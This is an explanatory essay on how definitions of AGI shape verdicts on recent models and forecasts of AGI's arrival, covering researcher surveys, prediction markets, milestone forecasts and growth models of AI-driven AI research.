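At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed on ten tasks, and on eight successes as strong evidence that a system deserved the "G" in AGI:

- follow a new film, laughing at the right moments, and answer questions about it;
- do much the same with a new novel;
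- write short biographies without obvious inventions;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- translate any mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check;
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help;
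- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms;
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, also on those terms.

When OpenAI launched Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of these tasks (a user quoted his comment in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). Earlier that summer he had conceded that current AI might manage up to two. Zero looks too harsh, since Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof and learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 with fewer actions than most people needed. Strictly, neither result is enough, because the tasks call for *any* proof and *almost any* game, and even a generous judge would have trouble counting eight successes.

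Most people would also struggle with these tasks. Three of them require prize-winning work, so a candidate who fails all three can pass at most seven. Very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, though Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, makes the related complaint that Marcus helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which compares a machine with an educated adult, and then moved the debate to a list on which several tasks look more like superintelligence. Forrester's objection to the prize-level tasks is good, but it doesn't support Huang's claim, because Astra hasn't met Hendrycks and colleagues' definition either.

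### Verdicts by definition

The table applies each definition to the best evidence available in December 2026. Where nobody has tested Astra, it uses results from other recent models, so claims about Astra alone have less support than the table suggests.

| Definition | Comparator | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | a person in conversation | results from earlier GPT models, which AGI Society cites | met |
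| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: an open-ended range of tasks | none | everyday use of language models since 2023 | met |
| Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI | the median skilled adult | no agreed list of tasks; mixed results on professional work | undecidable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | a well-educated adult | GPT-5 scored 57%; storing long-term memories remains a gap | not met |
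| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | people learning the same skill | better than the human median on ARC-AGI-3, but these games are a small part of what people learn | not met |
| OpenAI's charter, counting all paid work | the people who do the work | no model does most physical work, and whole projects usually fall short | not met |
| OpenAI's charter, counting only computer work | the people who do the work | 84.9% on GDPval, 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, no task passed at Epoch | undecidable |
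| Huang's definition of March 2026 | the founder of a $1 billion company | no such company yet | undecidable |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | from film-goers to Nobel laureates | at most two of the required eight, by Marcus's count | not met |

Several of these verdicts depend on a judgement, such as whether notes can count as a model's long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count them, so by their definition a model whose settings never change after training can't reach 100%. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman considers it a detail whether a system remembers by changing its settings or by writing in a scratchpad, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. If notes do count, it is impossible to say whether Astra reaches 100%, because nobody has published its scores on the ten abilities.

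GDPval and the Remote Labor Index still support opposite conclusions about computer work, and the Center for AI Safety published its results for the index before Astra's release. A score for Astra would help, but it wouldn't show how much of the world's computer work resembles either benchmark. Todd thinks models clearly don't meet the charter's definition, but he reads it as requiring that an employer would prefer an AI for almost any job, which is stricter than the charter's "most".

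Nobody can tell whether current systems meet Huang's definition, for a simpler reason. A model may be able to build a billion-dollar company before anyone has given it the chance, and few companies reach that value in three months.

### Disputes about facts, words and interests

Two people disagree about a fact if they would bet on different results of the same test. Marcus and Brundage made such a bet, which will be settled by the end of 2027. Whether models can finish jobs that last weeks and whether they improve with practice are also questions of fact. Part of the dispute between Marcus and Chen is factual too, since they would presumably expect different results from testing a model with excellent benchmark scores on unfamiliar problems.

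Agüera y Arcas and Bach, by contrast, might agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about what to call "general intelligence". Both could accept that today's models do an enormous range of things and needed an enormous amount of text to learn them. Agüera y Arcas applies the term to that range, while Bach reserves it for systems that learn from much less, so more data about Astra won't settle their disagreement.

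People also choose words for their effect on listeners. Todd worries that announcing AGI now is "rhetorically deflationary". His concern is that if life then goes on as usual, people may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and be unprepared for more capable systems. That may be a good reason to use the word sparingly, but it isn't evidence about what Astra can do.

Some of the people who describe current systems as AGI also have money at stake. Huang's company, Nvidia, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang announced in his post that 400,000 more GPUs were "coming online next". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, was raising about $3 billion when he praised the birthplace of AGI. Marcus called Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Siegler thinks Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it has become.

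Investors seem to have paid more attention to the model than to the label. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares in CoreWeave, a data centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Luria explained that Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead after about a year, which would have been good news for its partners whatever the model was called.

Financial interest doesn't predict everyone's position, though. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay in which Pachocki, who ran the research behind Astra, called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, could have gained publicity by certifying the first AGI, but wrote that there wasn't yet enough evidence.

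The incentives for calling a system AGI sometimes change. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue that a contractual threshold, like the AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, may reward delay and vagueness even when the technology stays the same. By September the clause was gone, and Brockman could welcome everyone to the AGI era without causing a dispute with Microsoft.

Musk had the opposite incentive in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Fletcher and Khan describe court filings in which he claimed that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI, which would have put them outside Microsoft's licence. That claim dates AGI to 2023, whereas Musk publicly forecast it for 2025, which he later revised to 2026.

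## How the definition changes the forecast

Someone who counts GPT-4 as AGI dates its arrival to 2023, while someone whose definition requires machines that can do every job may not expect it this century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews such forecasts for the research organisation RAND. It concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from different definitions, but that a good deal would remain if everyone used the same one.

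A forecast of AGI may be about any of three events. First, a system with the required ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Companies then put it into products that many people use. Later still, it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. These events may be decades apart, as they were with electricity, though software can spread faster. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

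### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) shows a forecast changing with the definition. In autumn 2023, the team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. They asked some about tasks and others about occupations.

The question about tasks concerned "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about occupations concerned "full automation of labor", which exists when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

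| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The table shows the dates when the average curve reaches 10% and 50%.

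It is puzzling that the researchers expect full automation 69 years after HLMI, because jobs consist of tasks. A plumber finds the leak, cuts the pipe and sends the bill. If machines can do each of these better and more cheaply than the plumber, it is hard to see what else the job involves. Doing the tasks in a sensible order may take further skill, but that is a task too. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and perhaps earlier, since some tasks don't belong to any job.

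The gap also appeared in an earlier survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2061 and of full automation within 122 years, or by 2138.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some of the others may have allowed for a war or a collapse. The people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular hard case may make "every occupation" seem further off than "every task", which is easy to agree to in the abstract. The word "occupation" may also make people think more of physical work. Some people may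 also have predicted when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

When the researchers named jobs likely to be among the last automated, they chose computing and mathematics most often (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77). Many of them evidently thought work like their own would be especially hard to automate, but within three years models were writing most of the major AI companies' code.

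Misreading seems to be a large part of the explanation, because even specialists misread these questions. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, which the survey told people to ignore. They also explain the 69-year gap by defining HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", wording they credit to an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Under that definition, the gap would need little explanation, since doing most jobs as well as a typical human is much easier than doing all jobs better and more cheaply. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the researchers checked it. People answering a long survey in their spare time probably read less carefully.

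Other answers suggest that the researchers weren't picturing every task. They gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, by 2050. That is three years after their forecast date for machines being better than people at everything. An AI solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, about three years after the survey.

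The form of the question also changed the forecast. Grace and colleagues gave a random half of the researchers fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI, but the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. The 2047 forecast is a compromise between these two results, about 2040 and about 2057.

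### Newer surveys

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the project's 2025 forecasting survey gave a median of 2030 for HLMI. This time HLMI meant AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task. Leaving out physical work must account for some of the 17-year difference from 2047, but the forecasters also answered about two years later, and people who volunteer to forecast AI may expect faster progress than researchers in general.

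The Forecasting Research Institute avoids such problems by asking different groups about the same measurable event. It runs a regular panel of AI experts and compares them with the public and with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, it asked about METR's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI can complete at a given success rate. The best model then managed tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these median forecasts:

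| | Time horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups nearly agreed about 2026 but were nine years apart on the later milestone. The longer forecasts are also hard to reconcile with the shorter ones. The experts expected the time horizon to grow about 2.3-fold in the last eight months of 2026, and then to take at least three more years to grow about 2.4-fold. The public expected it to double in eight months and then take a decade to grow less than three-fold. The person with the median answer may differ between the two questions, and progress might slow down, but the definition of the milestone doesn't explain why it should slow down that much.

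A precise question makes mistakes easy to spot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier survey round in which the median expert predicted that the best score on a test of difficult programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. The test's problems change, so later scores could be lower, but the forecast was clearly too cautious.

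Forecasts of AI progress have usually been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow.

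Even a percentage can need defining. The institute once reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030. But it had asked them what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario best matched events. An expert could answer 23% because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario and the rest would reject it, or because they saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

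### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about "general" AI. The first, as published in Metaculus (2023), uses tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. The second, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), uses tests that at least some people could pass. In both, a single unified system must pass every test.

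| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a very broad multiple-choice exam |
| Problem solving | beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT | solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
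| Action | learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using robotic hardware |
| Estimate in October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Estimate between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In 2020, the Metaculus estimate for when general AI would arrive was about 2070, according to Sarma and colleagues. By early December 2026 it had moved to 15 April 2030, and the question was still open.

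A system must pass every test, so the date depends on which test is passed last. Blockchain News reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, listed the tests for weakly general AI that models had already passed, which left only the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The game is hard to learn by trial and error because a beginner can play for a long time without scoring, but there is no commercial demand for an AI that can play a 1984 video game. People who forecast this question are therefore partly guessing when somebody will bother to run the test.

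This may be why the estimated date for weakly general AI became later while AI improved. The estimate was August 2027 in October 2025. By June 2026 it had slipped to June 2028 on Metaculus, and it then came forward to September 2027. Over roughly the same period, the estimate for general AI became almost three years earlier.

Requiring a system to pass several tests makes the forecast date later, even when none of the tests is unusually hard. Suppose a system has an 84% chance of passing each of four tests by 2029, and the chances are independent. It then has only about a 50% chance of passing all four by 2029, so that is the median date for passing all four, while the median date for each test alone is earlier. In reality, progress on one test tends to come with progress on the others, which makes the delay smaller.

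Sarma and colleagues suspect that the dates on forecasting sites are too early for AGI in a broader sense, because the sites need tests that somebody can check, and such tests are narrower than the idea. That is plausible for the general question, which doesn't require an AI to work independently for weeks or remember anything from the month before. But a narrow test can also make the date too late, since an AI that could run a company would still fail if it couldn't assemble a model Ferrari.

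Forecasts made under the same rules can also give different dates because they report different averages. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of Barnett's question on a betting site, gave an expected date of 2036. That is a mean, whereas Metaculus reports a median. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to 2029, 30% to 2035 and 10% to 2090. The median is 2029, but the mean is almost 2037 because the 10% chance of 2090 makes the mean later. The Manifold question also had few traders, so its date deserves less weight.

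### Separate milestones

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones instead of AGI. Todd recommends this approach because each milestone matters for a different reason. For example, automating coding would bring in revenue to fund more research, while automating AI research could speed up AI progress.

- An *Automated Coder* is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, as the AI Futures Project defines it.

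- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) can take over AI research. The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.

- A *Superintelligent AI Researcher* is further ahead. Its lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher.

- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could do all white-collar work.

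- An *artificial superintelligence* is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the median professional scored 100 and the best human 150, it would have to score 250.

The definitions of the Automated Coder and the SAR depend on what a company would choose, so nobody has to list the tasks or decide how to weight them. But no company is likely to fire all its researchers as an experiment, so outsiders will have to infer what it would choose, and managers inside the company may disagree about it.

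The project's dates have moved quickly. In the *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo gave the SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

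The main reason for the change was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. Because the definition of the SAR stayed the same, readers can tell that new evidence moved the date, which they can't do when someone announces a new date for AGI without ever having defined it.

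Forecasts that use the same definition still vary with the method. Lifland and colleagues got July or September 2027 for the SAR by extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which experiments to run. They got mid-2028 by extending AI companies' own reports of how much AI helps their staff, and February 2027 by adjusting their full model to match METR's estimate. They warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

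### Forecasters who share a definition

Comparing forecasts of the same event is a simple way to test Sarma and colleagues' claim. Several people have given odds that AI will be able to take over AI research.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | April 2026 | about 25% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | more than 50% by the end of 2027 |
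| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | somewhat under 50% by the end of 2027 |

The two November forecasts are close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with the AI Futures Project about 2027 but would be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows things down. The larger differences in the table are between forecasts from different months, and METR's report accounts for much of the change after August.

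Mowshowitz also lists six events that people may mean by AI "timelines". They range from the first system with some particular ability, through the point when people can no longer change the outcome, to the death of everyone. But he calls both a SAR and a TED-AI "superintelligence", a word that the AI Futures Project reserves for something well beyond either. A reader who took his "superintelligence" in 2027 in the Project's sense would think he is far more alarmed than he is.

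Other forecasters disagree widely even when they answer identically worded questions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them put the chance at around 81% or more, and another quarter at around 30% or less. These experts disagreed about what AI would be able to do, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled their disagreement the following year.

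People who disagree about when AGI will arrive often expect the same things in the near future, so they can keep disagreeing even after a lot of new evidence. Lifland's median for AGI was at one point about 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted the events of 2025 very slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance, so the result gives neither group a reason to change its mind.

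Experts also don't always know how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much their own date for HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot". Yet individual forecasts varied very widely.

Sarma and colleagues therefore seem right on both counts, but the share of the disagreement that comes from definitions depends on how fast a forecaster expects AI to improve. Suppose that one milestone needs AI twice as capable as today's on some scale, and another needs AI eight times as capable, which is two more doublings. The milestones are eight months apart if capability doubles every four months, but ten years apart if it doubles every five years. Lifland and colleagues expect very fast progress, so they can put a SAR in 2027 and give TED-AI about even odds of arriving by the end of that year. Someone who expects progress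 to be as slow as Erdil does would need to know which milestone was meant before predicting even the decade of its arrival.

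## Whether AI research done by AI would keep accelerating

Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Such a system could help build a better AI researcher, which could help build a better one still. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the feedback might instead speed up progress once and then fade. Forecasts of superintelligence depend heavily on which of these outcomes the forecaster expects.

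### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea into an argument with explicit premises. He calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

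1. Unless a "defeater" gets in the way, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again on that condition.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, unless a defeater prevents it.

"Before long" can mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2150 could accept every line.

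Chalmers gives two reasons to expect AI. The brain is a kind of machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate a brain on a computer. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of how to do it, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it too.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers expects them to use an "extendible" method, one they can keep improving to get more intelligent systems. Unlike having children, training a model has been extendible so far, since developers got from GPT-4 to Astra largely by improving the same general method.

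The step from AI+ to AI++ is the intelligence explosion. It depends on an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If each machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the 25th machine is nearly 11 times as intelligent as people. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine in the series exceeds human intelligence by more than about 21%.

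Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability explains why Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing also had colleagues, a government that needed codes broken, and centuries of mathematics to draw on.

A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. Chalmers's examples are disasters, a lack of inclination and active prevention. A war that destroyed the chip factories would be a defeater, and so would the ban that Sanders and Casar propose. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they don't stop machines from using their abilities. If each machine can manage only a smaller improvement than the one before, the proportionality thesis is false.

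The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in an article for the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published version defines them by comparison with people and mice, but it gives no scale on which "10% more intelligent" has a clear meaning. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers described the singularity as a *rapid* rise to superintelligence. A rise that took decades at each step would not be rapid, so the argument also needs a premise about speed.

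### Thorstad's objections

Claims about speed are the target of David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad, also a philosopher, takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that it rests on "undersupported growth assumptions", which neither Chalmers nor Bostrom manages to support. He has several reasons for doubt:

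- Long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so anyone who predicts one needs strong evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- A process with many necessary parts can go no faster than its slowest part.
- Every growing system eventually meets physical limits.
- Ability often grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power to make roughly steady gains in their ratings.

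Physical limits exist, but they may be far off. If software could become a million times as efficient before reaching one, its efficiency could double about twenty times. The demand for evidence was fair in 2024, and there is more evidence now. By METR's estimate, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in 2026 as in the past, mostly because of AI. But one acceleration doesn't show that others will follow. Judging whether an explosion would be prevented by ideas getting harder to find, or by slow parts of the research process, takes a model that compares these obstacles with the growth in research effort.

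### A model of the feedback

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain growth in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In its simplest form,

g = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

- S is the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing it needs to reach a given ability. Better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

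- g is the growth rate of S.

- R is research effort.

- λ (lambda) is how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the growth rate, because they repeat some of each other's work.

- β (beta) is how quickly improvements get harder. If β is 1, every doubling of S halves the growth rate, unless research effort increases.

- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

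While people do the research, R depends on how many researchers a company can hire. Once AI does the research, R depends on S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. If R rises in proportion to S, then g is proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, and growth speeds up when r is above 1.

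Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months. If r is 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. The doublings take 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months, and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to about 93 months, so software quality in the model becomes infinite in under eight years. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last.

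| Software quality, compared with the start | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| about 1,000 times | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| about 1 million times | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| infinite | 7.7 years | never | never |

A small difference in r is barely noticeable for the first few years but has a very large effect later, so someone who saw only the first doubling could not tell the three cases apart.

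Real software cannot improve infinitely. With r at 1.2, the hundredth doubling would take 35 seconds, which is far too short to train and test a new model. Signals inside a chip have a maximum speed, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, one of which must be the best. Some kinds of improvement may have much lower limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as efficient. As software nears such limits, improvements get harder and r falls below 1. An explosion in this model is therefore a temporary acceleration, which could last for three doublings or thirty.

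The model shows why Thorstad's point about ideas isn't decisive. Computer chips are a well-known example of ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors calculated that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. That increase is about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, so r is about 5. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, with an effort proportional to their transistors, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

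Chips couldn't do the research. His point about chess ratings is more damaging because it challenges the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to software quality. Doubling the computing power doesn't make a chess program twice as good, and it may not make an AI system twice as good a researcher.

### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which software quality and research effort each roughly triple every year, so r is about 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down.

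This estimate is very uncertain because researchers disagree about how fast software improves. The table uses several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and assumes in each case that research effort triples every year.

| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | r |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (the first stage of training, for the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (the first stage of training) | 1.0 |
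| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 |

The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than threefold, the same software progress implies a lower r.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has studied a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software while the number of chips stays the same. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. If r is 3.6, β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the model would reach infinity in little over a year. Forethought guessed overall that such an explosion had a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into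 less than one year, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into the same time.

These calculations assume that better software brings proportionately more research effort, an assumption that Thorstad's chess example calls into question. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the link using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. When r is 1, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points at least double research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point.

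Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%, based on what engineers say about how much AI helps them. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research productivity only about 1.5-fold. If companies stopped adding staff and chips, and β were 1, each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before. Companies are still adding both, so AI progress can speed up for now without sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the figure has been rising, and do not rule out that it will soon be high enough for progress to sustain itself.

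### Chips and experiments

Researchers also need chips to try out their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of models it released, and the rest went to experiments.

Suppose a project takes ten days, six for thinking and coding and four for running experiments. If AI cuts the six days to almost nothing, the project still takes about four days, so research goes about 2.5 times as fast. Adding more AI researchers wouldn't shorten the four days of experiments.

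Forethought replies, in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If the four days shrink to two, then to one, research can keep accelerating. This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. But if ideas that help a small model often fail on a large one, researchers may have to run larger experiments as their best models grow, which would use up the savings.

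Existing data can't settle this. If companies can replace researchers with chips, they should buy more chips when chips get cheaper relative to salaries. Economists have looked for this pattern, with inconclusive results. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. For instance, a company could randomly give some teams more people and others more chips, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would be expensive, and that a cheap substitute would be to ask managers what they would achieve with twice the people or twice the chips.

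Some work also has to happen in order. A researcher can't choose the next experiment until the last one has finished, however many colleagues can help. In a July 2026 Epoch AI report cited by *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argued that such limits could delay a singularity even after AI had taken over research. In the growth model, these limits make λ smaller.

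Better judgement about which experiments to run might make up for the shortage of chips, because a researcher who picks the right experiment first time needs to run fewer of them. This judgement has therefore become one of the most important things to measure in AI systems.

### Three tests of AI as a researcher

Three studies published between August and October 2026 gave AI agents progressively more of a researcher's job. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked models to invent a training method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a research question and asked for a paper.

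| | Jaffe and Sherburn | Owen and Bye | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | improve the score on a set problem | invent a training method that beats a strong existing one | answer an open question in a publishable paper |
| Human standard | the best of at least two experts per task | a recent published method | papers that experts had submitted to a leading conference |
| Resources | 40 hours on one chip | 3,000 chip-hours | six days, $3,000 of model use and credit for chips |
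| Best result | 2.3 times as efficient as the expert | 15% of the human method's gain | overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6 |

In TasteVal, the model being tested only describes experiments and reads reports on them. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do the same tasks under the same conditions.

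A model's score is its "compute multiplier". If the expert needs 40 hours on the chip to reach a result and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, although with only eight tasks the true figure could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.4. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

The quality of the models' final results rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right because the last hours of a project usually add little. If an expert's score goes from 95 to 100 in the last 20 of 40 hours, a model that reaches 100 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, although it was only five points ahead of the expert at that point. The multiplier is useful for judging how quickly AI can make routine improvements, but the quality of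 the final result is a better guide to whether AI can achieve results that people can't.

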